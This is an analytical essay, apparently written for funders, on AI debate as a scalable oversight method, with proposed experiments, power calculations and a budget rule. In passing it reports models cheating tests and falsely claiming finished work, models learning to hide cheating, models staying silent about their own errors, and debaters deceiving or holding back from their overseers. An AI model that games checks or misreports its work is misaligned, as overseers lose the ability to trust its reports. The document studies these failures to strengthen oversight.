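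Learning theory has a similar relation to debate. Resolution expects singular learning theory to show when and how developers can best influence a model during training, but leaves the question of what behaviour to aim for to scalable oversight. Theorists have proved that some reinforcement learning algorithms converge to good behaviour, though not for neural networks. Resolution hopes to prove results under simplifying assumptions and then bring actual training closer to those assumptions, rather than prove convergence for neural networks. Success would make debate more trustworthy, but it would not supply a reward to train on.

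### Automated alignment research

If AI agents can do alignment research, a funder might achieve more by buying computing power for them than by hiring people to work on debate. In 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic set AI agents to work on the weak-to-strong problem. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels, while human researchers closed 23%.

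Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. The people's method would then reach 64.6% and the agents' method 79.4%. But when Anthropic tried the agents' method at production scale, the improvement was not statistically significant. The agents may have found something that suited the models and data in the experiment. The non-significant result does not show that the true gain was zero, but it does mean that nobody should assume a 97% score will carry over to a real product.

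The 97% is also not comparable to the 45% that debate recovered in Google DeepMind's experiment, which started from a much harder baseline.

The experiment compares two kinds of researcher, not two methods of oversight. The agents could try many ideas because each attempt produced a score, and the score was meaningful because people had the correct labels. Agents could do parts of debate research in the same way, such as searching for rules that make judges more accurate on problems with known answers. In that case, automation would make debate research cheaper without replacing it.

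*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) later extended this to ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. The human comparison group had 28 people, each with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and a paper on the relevant failure. The researchers caution that people at leading AI companies might have done better, and that the results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training.

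In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts can reasonably disagree about whether the work is good. Raising a weak-to-strong score is fairly crisp, but alignment research ultimately has to determine whether the next model is safe to deploy, which is a fuzzy task. They argue that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none were trying to sabotage the work.

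Suppose agents write ten papers, each supporting the claim that a new model is not scheming. If each paper had an independent 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten mislead would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten mislead could be one in ten. Agents increase this risk because copies of one model share training data and blind spots, and because they can produce more papers than people have time to check.

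Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers cannot count on experiments to correct their mistakes, since deploying a misaligned system to see what happens could be catastrophic. They contrast this with physics, where experiments eventually corrected the belief that light travelled through an ether. They also cite evidence that current models misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished.

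Someone has to train the agents to make good judgments on questions that people judge badly. Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to do this: train on easier tasks and trust the model to generalise, or use scalable oversight, which includes debate. Debate has trouble combining findings that may share a flaw. This is a reason to fund work on that problem, but it does little to justify more debate experiments on short stories.

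Some evidence suggests that a critic would help. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes failed to mention glaring problems in its own work but identified them as soon as a user asked. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research attributes this to training, which penalises a model for drawing attention to its own mistakes. A second model rewarded for finding those mistakes has the opposite incentive. Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, is more optimistic about automation overall. Leike thinks the field only needs to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people can trust to do it, which would be much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. But people would still need a way to tell whether they could trust it.

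### Whether the methods would fail together

Funding several methods protects against failure only if the methods fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always failed in the same cases, that would happen 10% of the time, and the extra nine methods would add no protection.

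Dung and Mai checked seven alignment methods against seven general ways they could fail, such as sudden jumps in AI capability or collusion between AI systems. Ordinary human feedback, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training shared nearly all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering looked complementary, because the only weakness they clearly shared was that a model might behave well in training and then generalise badly. Dung and Mai concluded that researchers should do much more to find out whether the two work together.

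This is one of the best arguments for including debate in a portfolio, but it depends on a generous assessment of debate. Dung and Mai count debate as protection against models that pretend to be aligned, because theorists have proved that honest strategies can win. UK AISI's safety case shows that this protection also requires evidence that the debaters are not holding back, which nobody can yet provide. Without that evidence, debate shares two weaknesses with representation engineering, one of which is deception.

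The rest of the analysis is similarly tentative. Dung and Mai list amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They were also unsure how expensive debate would be, partly because they knew of no highly capable model trained with it. Google DeepMind has since trained a Gemini model with debate, which makes the method look more practical, though training was slower than with RLAIF.

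### Irving's case for a portfolio

Irving and the other founders of Resolution want to pursue their bets inside one organisation, so that a partial success in one area can fill a gap in another. There would be very few chances for this if separate groups exchanged ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrived within a few years. The founders also expect theory to make automation safer. An idea tested by both proof and experiment is less likely to be false progress than one tested only by experiment.

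The best objection to a portfolio is that it can spread scarce people too thinly. Resolution describes experienced researchers as a bottleneck and admits that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting from the same small group as everyone else. An approach that needs ten good people to make progress may achieve nothing with three, and several approaches could look promising at the same time without any of them getting further. I think the risk depends on how many approaches the portfolio includes. Resolution's target of 40 to 80 staff is probably enough for a few serious teams but not for every area on its list.

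### Yudkowsky's case against relying on alignment research

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued with Irving for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. The forum user gustaf published the exchange in *Transcript* (2026). Near the start, Yudkowsky said that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement with a hand gesture they had agreed on.

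Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, set out this position in *The Problem* (2025). They argue that AI will not stop at human ability, that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, and that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. They note that in one year, Go programs went from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best. If general ability improved in a similar way, researchers would have little time to learn from systems slightly more capable than people. They conclude that building superintelligence with anything like current methods should be expected to end in human extinction, and that governments need to respond aggressively.

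Irving's best reply is that research can support such a response. Resolution plans to look for obstacles to alignment as well as solutions, and it chose to stay independent of AI companies partly so it could speak out if it found only obstacles. A proof that a class of methods cannot work would help a government decide whether to stop a training run. Irving also wants governments to slow AI development now, so the two disagree less about policy than about whether the research has a chance of succeeding. A slower pace would also make some methods more useful, since developers who are not racing can afford training that costs several times as much.

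Yudkowsky's argument mainly affects how much a funder should spend on alignment research compared with policy. It lowers the value of debate, interpretability and weak-to-strong training alike, so it gives little guidance on how to divide money among them.

### Christiano's warning about time

Paul Christiano, one of debate's inventors, now leads the Alignment Research Center, which works on a theoretical backup in case current methods fail. He gave the Hinton Lectures in November 2026. By his and Wiblin's account of the lectures, training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and penalising the cheating sometimes teaches models to hide it better. Christiano calls the available fixes "promising but partial" and thinks none is reliable yet, so he argues in the lectures for slowing down.

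In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. That is compatible with funding debate as one of several approaches. If four approaches each had a 30% chance of working and were independent, there would be a 76% chance that at least one works, though the real figure would be lower because their failures are related. Christiano also expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. Debate training is one way to build a better grader, so it could be useful even if it eventually fails.

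Timing is a harder problem for debate. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. If the same chance applied every year, which is an extrapolation, a one-year project would have a 67% chance of finishing in time, and a three-year project only a 30% chance. That favours experiments on existing debate methods over new theory, and it favours work that AI agents can speed up. However, these forecasts are very uncertain, and slow research is most valuable if governments or companies manage to delay superintelligence.

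### Whether partial success breeds false confidence

Some alignment researchers worry that debate could do harm by working well enough to fix the visible problems and convince careful engineers and officials that the situation is under control, but then failing with a much more capable system. If the safety teams at several companies all worked on debate, a government might assume that experts considered it adequate, when the experts only thought it was the best they could get. People usually assume that anyone who can build a machine understands it, which is wrong for AI. It might also be impossible to recover from a single failure.

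The best reply is that this argument would count against nearly all safety work. Seat belts may have encouraged some people to drive faster, but they still saved lives. Work that removes some failures reduces risk unless people respond by taking much larger risks, and critics have not shown that they would. Defenders of debate also doubt that companies would adopt much stronger safety measures if weaker ones did not exist.

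The reply is convincing against the general argument, but AI developers may not get to learn from the first serious loss of control the way car makers learned from millions of accidents. The worry therefore seems a good reason to change what funders pay for. A grant for debate could require researchers to look for conditions under which debate fails and to publish what they find. UK AISI's safety case already lists its unsolved assumptions. The danger is greater if a company cites good average results from debate as evidence of safety without testing the assumptions behind them.

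### What AI companies would do anyway

A grant achieves little if it pays for work a company was about to do. Companies have commercial reasons to want models that make fewer mistakes, and Irving says they already train models on critiques written by AI. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts debate in a group of methods that use AI to align AI, and names most of the industry as the funder. An improvement like Google DeepMind's modest gain on mathematics problems could go straight into a product.

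But safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of the five companies in that review. The review estimated that more than 500 people, mostly at companies, worked on improving the behaviour of current models step by step. Resolution's founders believe that safety research inside companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental, because urgent work on the next model crowds out everything else.

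The answer probably differs from one part of debate research to another. Companies are likely to test whether a critic improves accuracy on code, since they can measure the result and sell it. They have much less reason to pay for:

- proofs about when honesty wins;
- experiments on people judging debaters trained to fool them;
- collections of arguments with well-hidden flaws;
- protocols that reject true answers when the argument is too fragile, which make a product less useful.

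Public and charitable money would achieve more if spent on these alternatives. Large training runs with leading models are a poor use of it, because companies already have the models, the computing power and a motive to do such runs themselves.

Dung and Mai are less favourable to debate. They argue that publicly funded projects should consider Scientist AI and amplification, because companies will not accept the loss of performance these methods bring, and that companies are well placed to study debate themselves. This makes sense for debate as a training method that improves products, but less so for the four kinds of work listed above, which no company seems eager to do.

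### What one more researcher adds

A rough calculation with illustrative figures combines these considerations. Suppose that increasing the workforce by 1% on an approach that can work raises the chance that it is ready in time by 0.1 percentage points. One more researcher then adds much more to a small field than to a large one. The calculation multiplies this gain by the chance that the approach can work, the share of the new researcher's work that would not have happened anyway, and the chance that developers would use the result.

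Suppose 50 people already work on debate. One more is a 2% increase, which adds 0.2 percentage points. If there is a 15% chance that debate can work, half of the new person's work would not have happened otherwise, and there is a 50% chance that developers use it, the result is 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0075 percentage points, or 75 in a million.

| Approach | People already working on it | Chance it can work | Work that would not happen anyway | Chance developers use it | Added chance of success, per million |
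|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 50 | 15% | 50% | 50% | 75 |
| Scientist AI | 25 | 15% | 90% | 10% | 54 |
| Interpretability | 250 | 25% | 40% | 70% | 28 |
| Automated alignment research | 200 | 30% | 20% | 90% | 27 |

Debate comes out ahead in this example because far fewer people are working on it, even though interpretability and automated research are more likely to succeed. But the ranking is sensitive to debate's inputs, which the next table varies one at a time.

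| Input for debate | Range | Added chance of success, per million |
|---|---|---|
| People already working on it | 20 to 300 | 188 to 13 |
| Work that would not happen anyway | 10% to 90% | 15 to 135 |
| Chance it can work | 5% to 30% | 25 to 150 |
| Chance developers use it | 25% to 75% | 38 to 113 |

Doubling any of the last three inputs doubles the answer, so the most uncertain input affects it most. The number of people changes the answer most, by a factor of 15, because nobody publishes a headcount and estimates depend on what counts as debate research. The same choice of definition changed the estimate of Resolution's spending on debate by about as much. The right number is how many people already do the specific work the new researcher would do, which may be close to zero for human experiments with trained debaters.

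The next most important input is the amount of work that would happen anyway, which changes the answer by a factor of nine. Whether debate can work changes it by a factor of six, though researchers argue about that far more. A funder could narrow down the two more important inputs by asking Google DeepMind, Resolution and the other large companies how many people work on each part of debate and what they plan to do in the next year. Some may refuse to answer, but asking costs almost nothing compared with a training experiment.

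The calculation assumes that the first few people in a field add the most, and its result could reverse if they don't. A new line of research may need several people, human judges and a lot of computing power before it produces anything. If so, one researcher working alone might add very little, and a funder would do better to pay for a complete small team or choose another approach.

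## Which experimental results should change the decision

Funders should decide in advance which results would change debate's share of the budget. Otherwise almost any result can look encouraging. For example, if a critic learns to pressure the judge while the solver keeps improving, supporters and sceptics can disagree about whether the experiment succeeded.

Researchers have proposed parts of the tests below. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for a set of debate questions on which a dishonest system could win with obfuscated arguments. Michael's *Empirical Progress on Debate* looks for judges who become more accurate as debaters get better at winning. Few researchers have given numbers, so all the numerical thresholds in the table are new proposals. The last column gives the source for the rest of each criterion.

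| Test | Counts towards a larger share | Counts towards a smaller share | Changes nothing | Origin of the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments with hidden flaws | Going from 30 to 300 steps raises liars' win rate by less than 10 points, and true answers lose no more than 10 points | Liars win at least half of the 300-step debates | Results in between, or flaws that are easy to find | Dataset: UK AISI. Thresholds: new |
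| Training with sealed answers | Debate beats the best RLAIF by 5 points in two subjects | No measurable gain in a test able to detect 5 points | A smaller gain, or too small a test | Harder-to-check tasks: Kenton and colleagues. Sealing and thresholds: new |
| Widening gap | A judge two model generations behind keeps at least half the gain of a judge one generation behind | The gain is gone at one generation | The gain shrinks by more than half but survives | Rising accuracy with stronger debaters: Michael. Thresholds: new |
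| People judging trained debaters | People beat unaided people by 8 points, and more training does not reduce this | Accuracy falls as training continues | A smaller but stable gain | High bar for people's accuracy: Irving. Thresholds: new |
| Best rival at equal compute | Debate leads by 5 points at the largest budget | A rival leads by 5 points at every budget | Any other result | Control for length: Arcadia Alignment. The rest: new |

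### How many judgments a test needs

Suppose people are right 50% of the time in one group and 58% in another. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. Each group then needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

judgments, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies and 7.85 follows from the 80% and the 5%. In this case *n* is 7.85 × 0.494 ÷ 0.0064, or about 600. If the second group were right 66% of the time, about 150 per group would be enough. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of judgments.

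The next table applies the same formula to published experiments, as if each had compared separate groups with accuracy near 50%.

| Experiment | Judgments or problems per group | Smallest difference it would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, people | about 100 | 20 points |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, people | about 1,600, if split four ways | 5 points |
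| Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiment, each task | 128 | 18 points |
| Elasky and colleagues, programming | 976 | 6 points |
| Elasky and colleagues, puzzles | 120 | 18 points |

These figures are only a guide. An experiment can detect smaller differences if it uses the same questions in every condition, but it may detect only larger ones if each person judges many debates.

Before recruiting, Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people, or 20 for each combination of five conditions and two prior beliefs. They chose this number to test whether prior beliefs change how well each method works, and they assumed a medium-sized effect, which for answers near 50% means typical differences of about 12 points. Their calculation does not show that the experiment could detect a difference between debate and consultancy. People were right nine points more often after debate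 than after consultancy, but an experiment with groups of this size would usually fail to detect a difference that small.

In the same study, people who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more from it than confident people did, which would matter if debate helps most where judges know least. The difference was not statistically significant, and detecting it reliably would take roughly 2,500 people in each group.

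Asking the same people before and after a debate requires far fewer participants than comparing two separate groups. About a quarter of Carro and colleagues' debate readers changed their answers. At that rate, 300 people are enough to detect an eight-point improvement, compared with 1,200 split between two groups. But people might also improve because they had more time to think, so the experiment still needs a control group. Adjusting the comparison between groups for everyone's first answer reduces the number of people needed per group from 600 to about 460.

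Experiments need more people if several judge the same debate. If three people read each debate and the correlation between their verdicts is 0.2, the sample must be 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 times as large, or about 850 judgments per group.

### Arguments with hidden flaws

A general set of questions is a poor way to test for obfuscation. If judges' accuracy is near 80% and liars hide flaws in one debate out of 20, detecting the effect on accuracy would take about 1,100 debates per group. The effect should be larger, and take fewer debates to detect, in a dataset where every false argument has a hard-to-find flaw.

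Computer programs are a good source of arguments with a flaw that is hard to locate. Researchers could take correct programs, plant one bug in half of them, and divide each program into 30 or 300 pieces. Alice argues that the program works and defends it piece by piece. If the program has a bug, Bob is told privately that it failed a test, but he may not mention the test. Neither debater knows where the bug is, so Bob is in the position of an honest debater who knows that a claim is false but cannot say why. Debates about the correct programs would show how often debate rejects true answers.

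The main measure is how much liars' win rate rises with debate length. If liars win 20% of short debates, detecting a rise to 30% takes about 290 debates at each length, while detecting a rise to 50% takes fewer than 40. A 50% win rate is a sensible point at which to lower debate's share, because a liar who wins half the time does as well as an evenly matched honest debater. Researchers should also record how often Bob finds the bug, to distinguish obfuscation from bad judging, and compare his rate with random guessing, which finds the bug in one long argument out of 300.

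A good result could just mean that the bugs were easy to find. To check, researchers could include some questions about whether a large number is prime, using numbers they made by multiplying two secret primes. If liars do no better on these questions than on the rest, the experiment probably cannot detect obfuscation.

A planted bug might also stand out because its style differs from the surrounding code. Researchers could fix this by having the same model rewrite every program, whether or not it contains a bug. They should also avoid keeping only arguments that have already fooled a model, or at least report how many they discarded. The datasets by Recchia and colleagues are useful for practice, but experts could identify the errors in them.

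The dataset should label arguments that one small mistake can overturn. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* does not solve this case, so if debate fails only on these arguments, that would be a reason to fund new theory rather than abandon debate.

### Training on answers the trainers cannot see

Google DeepMind's researchers could check accuracy during training and change the rules when it collapsed, but developers will not be able to check accuracy on the tasks for which they most need debate.

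A fairer test would use two teams. One collects questions about machine-learning experiments that somebody has run but not published, such as which of two changes to a model reduced its errors more. The other trains models on these questions by debate and by RLAIF, and sets word limits and decides when to stop without seeing any answers. The first team then scores the models and trains another model on the answers to find the ceiling. Repeating the test on a second subject, such as attempts to replicate biology studies, would show whether the result depends on the field.

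The baseline should be the best RLAIF the second team can build with the same judge, including penalties for solutions that impersonate the judge. Accuracy should be measured at the stopping point the team chose, not at the peak, which would give debate credit for stability.

Five points is more than twice Google DeepMind's gain at the peak. Debate training is slower and more complicated than RLAIF, so a smaller advantage might not justify the trouble, and a better baseline could erase it. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% takes about 1,250 questions for each method. If accuracy varies between identical training runs with a standard deviation of two points, four runs of each method are enough to detect a five-point gain, but detecting a two-point gain would take about 17.

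For tasks without clear answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach, scoring the results with a stronger model that takes no part in training. This is a reasonable start, but the same misleading arguments might fool both the stronger model and the judge. A gain that only another model has confirmed should not count towards a larger share for debate until people have checked a sample against real outcomes.

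The choice of task can also distort the result. If a model starts at 95%, debate can add at most five points. UK AISI wants problems on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse. On such problems, it would be easier to tell the effect of an oversight method from general progress. Kenton and colleagues point out that the judge in their own task had to decide whether the final answer was right, so even after spotting a flaw in the reasoning it might have to solve the problem itself. Debate should be more likely to help on tasks where finding one real error is enough for the judge to decide.

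### A widening gap between debaters and judge

Debate is supposed to work when the debaters know much more than the judge, but there are signs that it works only within a certain range of judge ability. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on consultancy in code, logic and mathematics only when the judge had a minimum level of ability. Carro and colleagues suggest that AI judges gain little if they are much weaker than the debaters or nearly as strong, but call this tentative because they did not vary the gap in ability directly.

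An experiment with five debater models of increasing ability and three fixed judges could change the decision about whether to prioritize debate. Both debaters should become stronger together in some debates and only the dishonest one in others, because a stronger honest debater can hide the effect of a stronger dishonest one. The experiment would measure how much each judge improves with debate over working alone with its best instructions, and the share of wrong answers it accepts.

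The thresholds depend on how developers are likely to use debate. If each generation of models judges the next, debate has to work across a gap of one generation. Testing it across two generations leaves a margin in case models improve faster than expected. If debate doesn't help a judge one generation behind, it would fail in the situation its backers expect.

Showing that a gain shrinks takes more data than showing that it exists. Researchers need about 3,100 verdicts from each of the two judges with debate, and as many without, to detect a fall from ten points to five. The judging would cost a few hundred dollars at the prices Elasky and colleagues paid for their programming debates. Finding enough suitable problems is harder. Elasky and colleagues found that most of the available benchmarks they surveyed were either too easy for current models or had unreliable answers.

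A judge that already knows the answers cannot improve much, so researchers should report its accuracy before the debate and leave out subjects where it is nearly always right. A strong debater that refuses to argue for a false answer will make debate look better than it is. Kenton and colleagues add that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, so even a good result with AI judges might not hold for people supervising much more capable systems.

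### People judging debaters trained to win

The closest experiments with people used debaters that had not trained against human judges. Researchers should first train debaters against an AI model that imitates human verdicts, then continue for several rounds with verdicts from real people, and have a new group judge the final debates. The debaters should choose their own claims, because a trained debater may steer towards questions that people tend to get wrong.

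The experiment needs four groups of about 600 judgments each. In the first group, judges work alone with a search engine and the same amount of time as the judges in the other groups. In the other three, they judge debates between untrained, partly trained and fully trained debaters, with one level of training per group. At nine minutes per judgment, the rate in an earlier human trial, the judging would take about 360 hours, a small expense compared with training the debaters.

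The eight-point threshold comes from Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which rhetorical tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 points. A smaller gain could disappear once debaters learned to use such tricks. How the gain changes as debaters are trained matters at least as much as its size. If people do worse when judging fully trained debaters than partly trained ones, they would probably do even worse with more training.

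Irving has said that future experiments with people should set a high standard for how well debate works, as the 2020 experiments did. An eight-point gain might raise people's accuracy from 50% to 58%, which is a reason for more research but not for relying on debate. A developer might want people to be right at least 90% of the time when they are confident enough to decide. Measuring that to within three points takes about 385 confident verdicts. If only 28% of verdicts are confident, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment, researchers would need about 1,400 verdicts in total.

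Researchers could start with human debaters. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposed experiments in which people take the place of AI systems, because some problems may appear only in realistic discussions. Michael and colleagues hired half of New York University's debate team for their experiments there. Paying a few skilled debaters whenever they fool a judge could reveal weak rules before anyone spends money on training.

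Human judges should see a random sample of the debates. Showing them only debates in which a trick fools an AI model would exaggerate the danger, and showing them only clear, well-argued ones would hide it.

### The best rival at equal compute

Debate uses more computing power than a single model, and that alone may explain any better results. Arcadia Alignment partly controlled for this by letting the solver's reasoning run as long as the longest debate transcript. A full comparison would also count the judge's work, the training of the critic, any human verdicts and the effort of tuning each method.

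The methods compared with debate should include RLAIF with a stronger judge, an untrained critic and weak-to-strong training. Each method should have a team that wants it to succeed, because researchers tend to put less work into a baseline than into their own idea. The teams would use the same sealed questions and three budgets, each three times as large as the last. Simple methods may do best on the smallest budget, and debate's backers expect it to show its advantage with a lot of training.

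If costs are equal, any real lead is worth having. The threshold is five points only because a funder cannot reliably detect a much smaller lead with four runs of each method. With enough runs and about 3,500 questions, a funder could use a threshold of three points.

The results of such a contest could be misleading in two ways. If every method scores close to perfect, as may have happened in Arcadia Alignment's experiment, the contest will show no difference between them. Accuracy is also weak evidence of how well a method works on models that are trying to deceive their trainers. Some runs should therefore start from a model that has learned to give subtly wrong answers, since a method that does slightly worse on average might still be better at correcting such a model.

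### What researchers say would change their minds

Arcadia Alignment comes closest to naming a result that would count against debate. It began with tasks that have checkable answers because, if debate training does not help there, it almost certainly will not help on tasks that are harder to check. It also considers success with best-of-*n* sampling necessary, though not sufficient, for success in training. Both conditions make small early tests worthwhile. But Google DeepMind's gain on mathematics has already met the first condition, so that condition is now of little use to sceptics.

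Other backers of debate have named open questions without saying which answers would make them stop backing it. Kenton and colleagues think the most critical question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks without checkable answers. UK AISI asks whether debate measurably improves performance, whether training reliably reaches equilibrium, whether unstable arguments are a real problem, and whether obfuscated arguments emerge as predicted.

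In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael wanted evidence that debate makes the trained models more accurate, not only their judges. He also expected competitive results to require as much investment as companies already put into human feedback. He may be right, but then a failed small experiment would be only weak evidence against debate. Funders who agree with him should therefore say in advance how large an experiment would have to be for its failure to change their decision.

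Of the people with doubts about debate, Barnes has asked most specifically for evidence that it reaches the right answer very reliably. A critic who thinks debate research may do more harm than good knew of no work likely to show when debate would fail catastrophically. A defender replied that researchers could train AI systems to sabotage research in a field similar to alignment and see whether oversight stops them. Neither the critic nor the defender said how much sabotage would have to get past oversight to settle the question.

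Google DeepMind, UK AISI and Resolution do not seem to have said publicly what result would lead them to cut their work on debate. Yudkowsky and Christiano do not appear to have named a result that would make them more optimistic about it either. A funder could ask them, and could ask grant applicants to commit to an answer before receiving funding.

### A rule for adjusting a programme

About a third of Resolution's grant is conditional. A funder could split a debate programme's budget in the same proportions but make the conditional part depend on results. A $6 million budget, for example, would have a $4 million base and a $2 million reserve. The rule below is a new proposal.

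- **Expand:** release the reserve, which increases the programme by half, if at least two of the five tests count towards a larger share and none counts towards a smaller one.
- **Cut:** halve the base if at least two tests count towards a smaller share and none counts towards a larger one. Also halve it if a rival leads at every budget and a second team gets the same result, because the money then has a better use.
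- **Hold:** in all other cases, keep the base as it is and spend part of it on the tests that are still unresolved.

The rule requires two successes because one could easily be luck. If debate had no benefit and each test had a 5% chance of a false success, there would be a 23% chance of at least one success in five tests but only a 2% chance of two or more. If debate worked and each test had an 80% chance of showing it, at least two of the five would succeed 99% of the time. These figures assume that the tests are independent, so different teams should run them where possible.

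A single bad result should usually change what the programme works on before it changes the programme's size. If dishonest debaters win with arguments whose flaws are hidden, money should move from training runs to new debate rules and theory. If human judges do worse when the debaters are trained, money should go to better judges and ways of restricting the debaters.

The funder should review the programme every year because AI is advancing quickly. If two reviews pass without usable results from at least two of the tests, the funder should cut the budget to the cost of the tests, so that the programme cannot stay the same size by never running them.
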